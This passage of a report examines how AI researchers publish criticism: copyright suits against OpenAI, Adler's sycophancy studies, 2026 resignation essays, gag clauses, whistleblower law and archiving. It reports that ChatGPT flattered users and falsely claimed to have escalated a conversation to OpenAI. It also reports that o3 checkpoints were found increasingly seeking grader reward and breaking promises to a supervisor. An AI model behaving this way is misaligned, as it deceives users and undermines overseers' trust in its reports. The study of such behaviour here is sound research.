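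Some lawyers agree with Balaji. *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use* (Charlesworth, 2025) disputes the industry's claim that a model learns only the parts of a work that copyright does not protect, and reaches a conclusion close to his. Balaji's legal position was respectable, though his mathematics did little to strengthen it.

### Court rulings since the essay

By late 2026, judges had not settled whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use. In an early ruling that Sag summarised, Judge Stephanos Bibas largely sided with the publisher Thomson Reuters against ROSS Intelligence, but that case did not involve generative AI. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was fair use, and called the technology "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes". Copyhype (2025), a copyright law blog, objected that a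 use is legally transformative only if it relates back to the original work, as a review does. Balaji had made a similar distinction with his example of the book critic.

Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for an AI company, Meta, but he disagreed with Alsup about market harm. He thought large numbers of competing AI-written works could defeat a fair use defence if authors produced evidence of it. Lee (2025), a law professor who testified to a Senate subcommittee about the two decisions, said the question had caused sharp disagreements, including among federal judges. Balaji's traffic figures are more relevant under Chhabria's reasoning than under Alsup's. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, but the Free Speech Center notes that their claim concerned pirated copies of their books.

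OpenAI's own case is before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, who received a dozen combined lawsuits in April 2025. According to their trade body, Digital Content Next, the news publishers begin their argument with substitution and the Warhol decision, as Balaji had. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reports that OpenAI cites studies suggesting that ChatGPT's answers do not replace the New York Times' work. The US Department of Justice also backed fair use for training in a September 2026 filing. As of 11 November, Stein had accepted 56 briefs from outside parties and had not yet ruled on fair use, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026).

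Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, thinks training ChatGPT's models is probably fair but fetching web pages and reproducing them in the chatbot's answers probably is not. Balaji had not drawn this distinction. If Stein agreed with the foundation, OpenAI could win on training and still be held liable for some of the lost traffic that worried Balaji.

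The lawsuit has also produced evidence that no former employee could have collected alone. OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs, according to PPC Land. MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026) reports that the company also told the court that at most 0.00007% of logs had reproduced text from the suing authors' books, usually a few dozen words. Balaji had already conceded that exact copying was rare, so these figures do not refute him. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million outputs ChatGPT produced before the company added a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). But both sides have blacked out much of their filings, so the public cannot check all of this evidence either.

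Some accounts of the essay made it sound more certain than it was. Bernoff, who found the matter less clear-cut himself, wrote that Balaji claimed to have proved that OpenAI's use was not fair. Balaji had concluded only that none of the four factors "seem to weigh in favor" of fair use. The New York Times was more careful, describing a mathematical analysis that "seeks to show" that ChatGPT's outputs are not fundamentally new, according to a blog's copy of part of the story (*Fair Use*, 2024).

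### Adler and the flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later. It admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its pre-release checks had not included a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users who tried it had responded well.

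Adler published *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (Adler, 2025) six days after that admission. His former team had built tests of whether ChatGPT could trick people into accepting insecure code or persuade them to vote a certain way, so he knew how OpenAI looked for bad behaviour before a launch. He wanted to know what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one, and whether the company had solved the problem. He also raised the more worrying possibility that preventing such behaviour might be well beyond what developers could yet do.

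Adler's experience helped him choose what to test, but he could not test the version that had caused the trouble because OpenAI had already moved users to an earlier one. Outside testers often face this problem, since a company can replace a model at any time. A later researcher who gets a different result may have tested a different model. OpenAI can keep every version and run the same questions on each, so its promise to add sycophancy tests was more useful than any single outside test, provided it kept the promise and published the results.

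### Allan Brooks's million words

Later that year Adler studied a single conversation. Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian with no history of mental illness, had talked to ChatGPT for about a month and become convinced that he had discovered a new form of mathematics. With Brooks's permission, Adler worked through more than a million words of transcripts. He didn't need OpenAI's help to get them, because users can share their own conversations.

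Adler analysed the transcripts with a set of classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had released for studying the emotional effects of ChatGPT. Each classifier is a program that labels whether a message shows a particular behaviour. *ChatGPT Delusions*, a news article about the study, gives the results for 200 messages. The classifiers found "unwavering agreement" with Brooks in more than 85% of ChatGPT's replies and marked more than 90% as affirming that he was unique.

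Anyone could have used these classifiers, although someone new to the field might not have known they existed. The results suggest OpenAI could have spotted the conversation with tools it had helped build. The company called its work with MIT a valuable first step but did not commit to using the classifiers in its products.

The percentages are weaker evidence of how ChatGPT normally behaves. If the 200 messages were a random sample of the conversation, the 85% figure would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, but only for that conversation. A larger sample of Brooks's messages would not show how often other people have similar experiences. ChatGPT may also agree with people often when nothing is wrong. A researcher would need the same scores for ordinary conversations to know how unusual Brooks's case was, and OpenAI has by far the most ordinary conversations to score.

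Adler's inside knowledge mattered more for what happened at the end. When Brooks realised that his discovery was worthless, he told ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI", and repeatedly told him that it had flagged the problem, but it had done neither. Adler told Fortune (2025) that these false claims disturbed him because he had worked at OpenAI for four years and knew how its systems worked. He said he could sympathise with a user whom ChatGPT had misled. One transcript is enough to prove that ChatGPT can make such a false promise, so this finding does not depend on the classifiers or on a large sample.

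Press coverage tended to generalise from Brooks's case. Briefly ran the headline *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, although Adler had analysed one man's conversation and could not establish from it what had caused the delusion. Adler invited some of this by writing that what ChatGPT had been telling users was "probably worse than you think". Futurism at one point confused Adler with Brooks, writing that Adler had realised that the chatbot was stringing him along and that his mathematical discoveries were nonsense.

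### Other tests from outside

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Adler's scoring of the Brooks transcript, but other researchers have studied the same kind of behaviour with more people or more models. A team whose work Stanford HAI describes examined delusional conversations from several real users and found a similar pattern, in which the chatbot affirmed and encouraged strange or grandiose ideas. This supports Adler's description of how such conversations can develop. It cannot show how common they are, because the team studied people who had already got into trouble.

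Simulated users make it easier to compare chatbots. Researchers at City University of New York and King's College London tested the same invented delusional user on several chatbots. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports that Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and a newer version of ChatGPT discouraged them. This is some evidence that OpenAI had improved ChatGPT since Brooks used it. McGill University describes another test, by researchers in London, that put 16 scenarios to eight models for 12 turns each. If each model went through every scenario once, the test produced 1,536 turns. These conversations were scripted and far shorter than Brooks's month-long conversation.

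Outsiders also have to decide how to reach the model. Most use the companies' developer interface because it is easier to automate, but ordinary people use an app or a website. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared the two in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. The paper notes that researchers almost never test the chat products people actually use, so a careful experiment may still describe something slightly different from what Brooks saw.

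OpenAI can measure how common these problems are. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Santa Clara University. That would be about 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. The New York Times published an opinion article by Adler the next day. He had already warned in his newsletter that AI companies would be "more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company". Outsiders cannot recalculate OpenAI's estimate without its logs.

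Companies sometimes publish less flattering numbers. In 2026 Anthropic examined conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance and found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, according to a passage that Willison quotes. Adler could score Brooks's transcript because Brooks gave it to him, but he could not produce comparable figures for ChatGPT.

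## Resignation essays of 2026 and contracts that bind former staff

Three researchers who resigned in 2026 wrote mainly about how their companies behaved. Alex Turner described his failed campaign against a military contract at Google DeepMind, Jacob Coxon warned the public about Anthropic and OpenAI, and David Robinson criticised OpenAI's culture. Outsiders will find these accounts much harder to check than the arguments and tests that Suchir Balaji and Steven Adler published after leaving OpenAI. Limits on publishing had helped persuade Miles Brundage to leave OpenAI, but these three stressed other reasons. How much former staff can safely say depends partly on their contracts. In November 2026, DeepMind employees in London were protesting against a clause that bans them for life from criticising the company.

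### Turner's campaign

Turner, a research scientist who worked on AI safety, begins *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) with the killing of at least two people by US Department of Homeland Security officers in January 2026. He learned that Google sold cloud services to parts of the department and wanted the company to stop. He doubted that a petition, or even 100 resignations, would persuade Google, so he looked for one person it could not easily replace. He chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

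The campaign grew in February, when the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models and threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk if the company kept its contract's limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Turner urged colleagues on an internal channel to stand with Anthropic, and more than 125 people reacted to his message with a heart. He approached them privately, and he and a few friends gathered about 250 signatures on a petition asking Dean to stop any similar deal at Google. In March, Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic after Turner contacted him about it.

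Dean also had lunch with Turner that month but did not take up his idea of leading a board to review military contracts. On 1 April Turner sent his plan for the board to Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Turner never received their assessment. On 27 April the press reported that Google had signed a classified deal allowing "any lawful government purpose", and Turner decided he could not stay.

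In 2018, a staff revolt made Google back away from a Pentagon contract. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, judged that employees' leverage now appeared limited. When Turner wrote his essay, he knew of only one other person who had left over the deal. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reported that by October the BBC had spoken to several DeepMind workers who objected to the company's military work, some of whom had recently resigned.

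### The proposal and Google's position

Turner has published the plan he sent to Hassabis as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* (Turner, 2026), with "The Company" in place of Google's name. Readers can judge its terms but cannot compare them with the exact text that DeepMind's policy staff received. He wrote the original 25 pages in his own time, using vacation days. That may have made the plan easier to release, because it weakened any claim by Google to own it.

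The proposal sets two limits on what governments may do with the company's AI. The first requires a person to exercise real control over each decision to use force, which rules out systems that work too fast for genuine human judgment. If software recommended 240 targets an hour and one officer approved them all, the officer would have 15 seconds for each, so the system would probably not be allowed. The second forbids using bulk data to profile people who are not already specific subjects of an investigation. An agency could ask the AI to analyse a named suspect's records, but not to search millions of people's purchases for likely troublemakers.

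A board of seven senior staff would review contracts that might cross either limit, normally within ten business days. Four members would come from AI research, two from the division that sells to governments, and one would be an independent expert. The board could not block a contract. The company's AI staff would learn from a yearly report how often the chief executive had overridden the board's findings.

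The proposal is the most useful result of Turner's campaign because it is detailed enough for another company or a legislator to borrow from. But it has weaknesses. The yearly report would go only to employees, so the public would learn about an override only through a leak. The chief scientist would appoint the board, and Dean, who held that post, left Google within months. Turner planned for the board's chair to take over in that case, but this would work only if the board already existed. He also concedes that the Pentagon would have refused his terms. He hoped that Google would then walk away, perhaps with other companies.

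Google's managers defended the deal to staff by saying that providing access to its commercial models, on "industry-standard practices and terms", was a responsible way to support national security. Hassabis told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles" and that they had always required benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner's argument is stronger, because Google said in its 2018 principles that it would not pursue weapons or some kinds of surveillance, and in February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing new principles without those bans.

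The contract is harder to assess. In press extracts that Turner quotes, the parties agree that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google gets no right to veto lawful government decisions. Turner reads "should not" as non-binding, and the lack of a veto supports his reading. But near the start of his essay he says that the deal has no restrictions on these uses, and he quotes the clause only much later. The summary in OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), labelled "AI generated", repeats the claim that there are no restrictions and leaves out the clause.

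### The essay as evidence

The essay is strongest where Turner reproduces documents. He prints his email to three Google executives and several of his internal messages, and he links to news reports about the negotiations. These show what he asked for and when, but much less about how anyone answered, because he decided not to quote people's private words without permission.

He acknowledges that under that rule readers "can't verify my characterizations", and that his restraint "cut content which would have supported my arguments". That may well be true, but readers cannot tell whether the missing material would also have helped the people he criticises. He says almost nothing about what Dean told him at lunch. His paraphrase is the only evidence he gives for his claim that senior managers kept assuring him Google would never sign such a deal, and for his account of the policy staff, who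 he allows may have had a legitimate reason for not replying.

Turner also infers that Dean never threatened to resign over the contract, because it contains no binding limits, but his evidence doesn't support this very well. He mentions another senior person who worked hard to stop the deal, and that person's efforts didn't visibly change the contract either. Dean may have pushed too, without success. A threat to resign might have carried more weight than ordinary lobbying, as Turner believes, but nobody outside those conversations knows whether Dean made one.

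He thinks his work on the court brief, for which he recruited eight of the 18 DeepMind signatories, made the Pentagon more hesitant about Google. The New York Times reported that Google employees' signatures had worried some officials, which supports his claim. He also mentions that Google had withdrawn in February from a Pentagon contest to build drone swarms after an internal ethics review, which complicates his case.

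Turner had to correct the essay within weeks. He had written that Dean "remains at Google despite his pledge", and had argued that those who signed the pledge should explain themselves, renounce it or quit. On 5 August he added a note saying that Dean had left. He wrote in the note's heading that Dean was "honoring his pledge", but acknowledged underneath that no public information connects the departure with the Pentagon deal. Dean and the colleagues who left with him said they wanted the fun and freedom of a startup. Leaving brought Dean's conduct into line with the pledge, but the heading could easily make readers think the pledge was why he left.

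Turner left the outdated sentences in place, so readers who skip the note may still be misled. The same sentence about Dean appears in the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Why I left Google DeepMind*. The newsletter Transformer also published a version, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, which makes it harder for a correction to reach everyone who read the original claim.

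On LessWrong, many of the comments thanked Turner for taking a stand. Commenters there had raised technical objections to DeepMind's report on sparse autoencoders, but they had no way to check Turner's account of private meetings. A moderator described the post as partly a detailed record and partly a "social move" to make DeepMind face consequences for its conduct. Turner plainly wanted to persuade people, but he was unemployed when he published the essay, so he had no new employer to please. He had turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team.

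### Coxon's warning

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. In September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Harici's *Researcher quits Anthropic and warns AI firms gamble with lives* reproduces the post, in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports his view that the two companies cared more about beating each other.

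He worried mainly that AI systems would learn to improve themselves. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), he expected this to produce "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and acquire real power. His experience helping to train such models is a reason to take the forecast seriously, but in these passages he offers no experiment, internal document or particular incident that would let readers test it.

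His statement about his colleagues comes closer to new evidence, because he had worked beside them. He said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, publicly agreed that he and his colleagues believe AI could kill everyone, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Hubinger added that Anthropic was doing its best but did not have a plan for developing the most advanced systems safely.

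Hubinger was giving his own view, not the company's, but outsiders can learn more from his reply than from most corporate responses. He was a current employee in charge of the relevant work, and he had confirmed part of a departing colleague's criticism. The company's leaders did not dispute that the danger was serious either. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had signed the same public appeal about AI as Coxon and more than a thousand other researchers. The disagreement was over whether a company that believes the danger is serious should keep building AI.

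Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic before any of his shares vested, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he was two months short. He therefore gave up the shares by leaving, and could not profit from exaggerating the power of Anthropic's technology. This is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong about the future. When Axios reported this, his post had more than 115 million views.

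### Robinson and the safety reports

Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the safety team's work on transparency, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. He oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. Outsiders rely on these reports to learn what a company found when it tested a model, so his opinion of how OpenAI produced them would be very valuable.

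In his Atlantic essay of 3 October, he wrote more broadly that the company's "culture is broken" and argued that AI laboratories should operate with the care of nuclear power plants. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports his complaint that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next with too little room for caution. He also objected to its practice of releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as systems became more capable.

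Robinson saw the hurried pace himself, so that part of his essay is testimony. His comparison with nuclear plants is an argument, which readers can judge without trusting him. In the passages that news outlets quoted, he did not name a safety report that managers had softened or a test they had skipped. Readers would have learned more about the 12 reports from one such example than from a general verdict on the culture, but giving one might have broken his confidentiality agreement.

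OpenAI replied that it continued to strengthen its safety and security practices. That does not address his main point, because a company can keep improving its safeguards and still discover each failure only after a launch.

The day before he wrote, the Wall Street Journal had reported that three alignment and safety researchers were no longer at OpenAI. The company said it had removed three employees for handling sensitive information outside its established procedures. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, accepts that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets. But he argues that nobody can judge the dismissals without knowing what kind of information was involved. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported no link between the dismissals and Robinson's resignation.

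### DeepMind's lifetime ban

A non-disparagement clause could forbid Robinson's remark about a broken culture, even though the remark reveals no secret. In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that many DeepMind employees in London had to sign such a clause to get the job, and that it still applied after they left. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens of them had joined an internal discussion about the clause, and that some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. Staff wanted Google to change the contracts so that they could speak about the risks of AI without worrying about legal consequences. The employees who described this to the Post spoke anonymously.

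Google told the newspaper that it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and did not plan to enforce the clause against people who had left. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes an employee's reply: "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." The employee has a point, because a company can change its plans, and a researcher deciding whether to publish a critical essay has to consider what Google's lawyers might do years later. A signed release would settle the matter, and Google would give up very little by granting one if it doesn't intend to sue.

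Accounts differ on how Google has changed its new contracts. The A.V. Club says the company has begun removing the clause. According to Jornal 24 Horas' *Funcionários do Google querem ‘revelar a verdade sobre a IA’* (2026), Google said that under new contracts the clause stops applying when the job ends. If so, new employees still could not criticise Google while working there. Google has not updated the older contracts, so the people who have been at DeepMind longest, and probably know most about it, remain bound.

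The A.V. Club also calls the clause an "NDA", the usual abbreviation for a confidentiality agreement. This makes the staff's demand sound larger than it is. If Google deleted every non-disparagement clause, former employees could call the company reckless but still could not publish its internal test results.

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an exit agreement that banned them from criticising the company for life. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and said the equity was worth about 85% of his family's net worth. After the story appeared, Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed by the threat to take back equity and that OpenAI had never done so. The company went further than promising not to enforce the ban. It removed the terms from its exit papers and told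 former staff it was releasing them from the ban, except where the promise not to criticise was mutual.

Balaji, Brundage and Tom Cunningham all left OpenAI after that change, which made it easier for them to criticise the company.

### Whistleblower law and publication

Lawmakers designed whistleblower laws mainly to protect people who report danger or wrongdoing to someone who can act on it. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the clearest example for AI companies. It bars developers of the most powerful models from punishing or silencing employees who report certain risks and whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

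The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken California's transparency rules for such models or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a "catastrophic risk". The threshold for that term is a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but the law does not list journals, conferences, newspapers or social media.

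While he worked at OpenAI, Robinson was probably one of the employees SB 53 protects, but the law would have covered a report to the attorney general, not an essay in The Atlantic. Coxon trained models and may not have been a protected employee. Turner would have faced a further obstacle. He objected that Google had agreed to any use the government considered lawful, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

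British law matters more for DeepMind's London staff and is broader. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers in any kind of job who disclose a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to someone's health or safety, damage to the environment, or an attempt to conceal any of these. The worker must reasonably believe the disclosure is in the public interest. No contract term, even a lifetime ban on criticism, can legally prevent a protected disclosure.

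The simplest way for a worker to be protected is to report to the employer or to an official regulator for the subject. The act can also protect someone who tells the public, but on stricter conditions. The worker must reasonably believe the information is substantially true and must not be acting for personal gain. Unless the matter is exceptionally serious, the worker must usually have raised it with the employer or a regulator first, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. Going public must also be reasonable in the circumstances, which an employment tribunal judges partly by who received the information.

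If a DeepMind researcher found that a chatbot was encouraging suicidal users to harm themselves, told managers, and saw nothing change, the act might protect the researcher for publishing the evidence. It would be much less likely to protect the researcher for publishing a comparison in which Gemini did worse than a competitor's model, because a poor score doesn't usually show a danger or a breach of the law. The act covers only information, so a general opinion that DeepMind has lost its way would not qualify.

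Most of the critical research that companies have resisted is more like the Gemini comparison than the case of the dangerous chatbot. Satrajit Chatterjee's chip-design paper, for example, did not report a danger to anyone's safety, and neither SB 53 nor the British act would have given him a right to publish its findings.

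## What each route loses or distorts

Without a legal right to publish, researchers need either their employer's permission or a way to publish without it. With permission, for example, OpenAI staff and an outside organisation published a study together in July 2026.

### What OpenAI's cooperation made possible

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether OpenAI's o3 model had learned to seek high scores from its grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers during training. Most of the team worked at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. A model that does what its developers intend behaves identically to one that only pursues high scores, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers had to create cases where what the grader rewarded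 differed from what the developers wanted.

The researchers did this with fictional documents, such as memos, news stories and academic papers. In one set, the grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leaders preferred the opposite. The researchers trained one copy of the model on this set and another on a set with the preferences swapped. If each copy then wrote code in the style the grader preferred in its documents, the model was following the grader. Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might have recognised the test or disbelieved the claims. The documents had to cover both sides because, in early trials, models that learned only one party's preference assumed the others shared it.

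The team used four checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. For each one, it tested three features of coding style and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law. Testing the preferences in both directions took 36 retrained copies per checkpoint, 144 in all. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence grew as o3's training went on, while the relative influence of the other three authorities changed much less. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

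Another test, on honesty, required the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping its word and finishing the job. The latest checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents said the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% when they said the grader rewarded honesty. For the earliest checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Changing the documents therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 late in training (0.87/0.13 divided by 0.09/0.91), but only by about two early on.

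This finding reflects badly on how OpenAI trains its models, but releasing it was not especially damaging. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the 87% rate does not apply to the o3 that the public used, and OpenAI had since built GPT-5.6. Højmark and colleagues also had only one training run and mostly short tasks to study.

Nobody could have done this study without OpenAI. The company has not released the checkpoints, and one of its researchers, Jenny Nitishinskaya, did most of the training. A university coauthor could not lawfully have received the checkpoints, nor could a departing employee have taken them. An anonymous poster could have quoted the results, but readers could not have reproduced them.

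Outsiders can use the method on models that anyone can download. Højmark's team did so with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and a version that learned to cheat on coding tests when Redwood Research, another safety organisation, trained it. On one feature of coding style, the average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points for the original and 86 for the cheating version. But only OpenAI's checkpoints could show the same tendency growing during the training of one of its commercial models.

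When a company approves a paper, readers may also be unable to tell whether it asked for changes. The main text of the paper, for example, does not mention OpenAI's publication review. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) write in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that academic partnerships with AI companies typically give researchers very limited access and require the company's approval to publish. A company can therefore choose which questions these academics study and which findings they publish.

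### The routes compared

The table compares five routes around review. Nicholas Carlini's papers are not in it because they came out under Google's name.

| Possible loss | Outside coauthor or second post | Leaked draft | Signed post by current staff | Anonymous post | Publishing after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data | None: "Stochastic Parrots" was a survey | Google kept the 20 TPU blocks | Outsiders could not test Jones's claimed bypass | The Llama 4 writer showed no records | Cunningham left ChatGPT usage records at OpenAI |
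| Outside checking | Little: FAccT reviewed "Stochastic Parrots" | Peer-reviewed chip tests took over three years | Nobody reported rerunning DeepMind's experiment | Little: Shao's team tested HonestAGI's formula | Nobody can check Turner's private conversations |
| Named authorship | Three authors of "Stochastic Parrots" lost credit | "Stronger Baselines" named no authors | None: DeepMind's researchers signed | HonestAGI's members remain unidentified | None: Balaji signed his essay |
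| Completeness | Little: El-Mhamdi's paper still criticised Google | The leaked chip paper was an older draft | Not known | HonestAGI's original page disappeared | Turner left out private remarks |
| Timeliness | Google's review stalled El-Mhamdi's paper | Little: the chip draft appeared within a week of refusal | Jones's letter was offline for about six weeks | Little: HonestAGI posted four days after Pangu's release | Adler could not test the withdrawn update |
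| Readership | Coverage of "Stochastic Parrots" favoured the quarrel | Not known | Jones's letter drew more notice after Microsoft had it removed | Many people read altered versions of the Llama 4 post | None: Coxon's post passed 115 million views |

The biggest difference is access to data, which depends more on the kind of research than on the route. A survey, a theorem or a calculation on public files loses almost nothing when done outside the company, but a study of how people use ChatGPT can't be done outside unless OpenAI releases the records or users share their own conversations, as Allan Brooks did with Steven Adler. Outside critics therefore tend to produce arguments and tests of public products, while companies keep most of the evidence about how people use those products.

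Omitting a name affects different people on different routes. The Google authors lost credit when their names were removed from "Stochastic Parrots", but readers could still judge the argument. Because the Llama 4 writer stayed anonymous, readers lost their main way of judging the claim.

The routes differ less in outside checking than the table might suggest, because formal publication does not guarantee much of it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none of which cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Ten papers are too few to describe the field, and the pilot also found that they stated their limitations well. Still, the leaked chip-design draft eventually prompted more outside testing than many published papers receive.

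### Citations and broken links

A blog post can be as sound as a paper and still be harder for later researchers to find. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of peer-reviewed work, left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, though it acknowledged they were central to discussion in some communities. A later review that followed the same rule would miss DeepMind's report on sparse autoencoders.

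Research databases also have gaps. Strauss and colleagues found that OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, included most arXiv papers but omitted papers on company websites. It had none from Anthropic, so they had to collect that company's research from its own site. A paper that a company approved can therefore go uncounted because of where the company published it.

Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, lists some Effective Altruism Forum posts, but users complained in *Google Scholar is now listing some EA Forum posts* that it listed the posts under the wrong titles. *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum* reports that neither forum offered an easy way to cite its posts in academic papers. In a comment there, the writer known as Gwern explained how he got his own website into Google Scholar with a few machine-readable tags, so part of the problem is easy to fix.

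Preprints have a clear advantage over blogs for citation. *Everyone Else Does It* (2025), a study of computing researchers, describes preprints as permanent, dated records that others can cite. It also cites evidence that journal articles first shared as preprints get more citations than other journal articles. That evidence compares only journal articles, so it does not measure how many citations an author loses by choosing a blog.

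Better evidence exists on how badly the web preserves informal work. In *Scholarly Context Adrift* (2016), Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues examined about a million links from scientific papers to blogs, project sites and other ordinary web pages. Only about 30% of the links had an archived copy matching what the citing author had probably seen. More than three quarters of those pages had since changed on the live web. Alex Turner's essay is a mild example, since citations from July 2026 now lead to a page with an added note about Jeff Dean's departure.

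Other links stop working. *Grey Literature in Software Engineering* (2021) checked 1,246 references to blogs and other informal sources in published literature reviews and found that only 51.5% still led to the source. About a quarter had never included a web address, and the rest had access problems.

Where authors post their work also affects whether it stays online. *Research Artifacts in Software Engineering Publications* (2024) checked links to code and data in papers from 2017 to 2022 and found that 9.4% had failed overall, compared with 32.6% of links to temporary file-sharing drives and 11.8% of links to personal homepages. A GitHub link fails only if someone deletes or hides the page, as apparently happened with HonestAGI's. Carlini, Suchir Balaji and Tom Cunningham all used personal sites. Balaji died a month after posting his essay, so keeping it online there depends on other people.

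Libraries have only begun to preserve blog posts. Ochsner and Pampel's *Requirements for a cooperative information infrastructure* (2026) draws on a study of 866 German scholarly blogs. Few blogs outside one hosting platform gave their posts a DOI, a permanent identifier that helps readers find a document if its address changes, and the German National Library had archived only some of the blogs. Most of the 866 blogs were in the humanities and social sciences, where that platform is strongest, so blogs about AI may do better or worse.

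### What arXiv and conferences accept

Posting work on arXiv could avoid many of these problems, but arXiv has become more selective. *Attention Authors* (2025) announced in October that arXiv's computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after they had passed peer review at a journal or conference. 404 Media quotes arXiv's complaint that AI had made such papers "fast and easy to write". The Decoder reports that arXiv saw this as enforcing an old rule, and that the requirement did not affect ordinary research papers, including those on technology's effects on society.

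Emily Bender called "Stochastic Parrots" a survey and position paper, so under this policy she could have posted it only after FAccT accepted it. El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi's survey of theorems and an essay like Balaji's might face the same obstacle, but the chip-design experiments would not. The policy therefore restricts surveys and arguments most, although they are the kinds of critical research that lose least when they move outside a company.

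In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) estimated how much each section of arXiv could lose under the policy. They used an existing model to sort papers by title and abstract. It labelled 49% of papers in Computers and Society as reviews or position papers, compared with 2% in computer vision. They warned that the policy could halve the Computers and Society section, though this is an upper limit because authors can still post such papers after peer review. They also found that AI-written text was more common in reviews, as arXiv had said, but that other papers accounted for almost six times as many AI-written papers because there were so many more of them.

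Universities give their authors an alternative. In response to the policy, Stanford Libraries told the university's researchers they could put position papers in its repository and get a DOI immediately. Someone who has just left OpenAI without another job would have to find another archive.

Since January 2026, arXiv has also required most first-time authors in a subject to get an endorsement from an established author in that field, and an institutional email address is no longer enough. The endorser should know the author or see the paper, but only has to check that the paper suits the subject, so an endorsement does not mean the findings are correct. Carlini would not need one because he has published in his field for years, but a junior employee with a first critical paper would. An anonymous author would have to contact at least one person in the field to get one.

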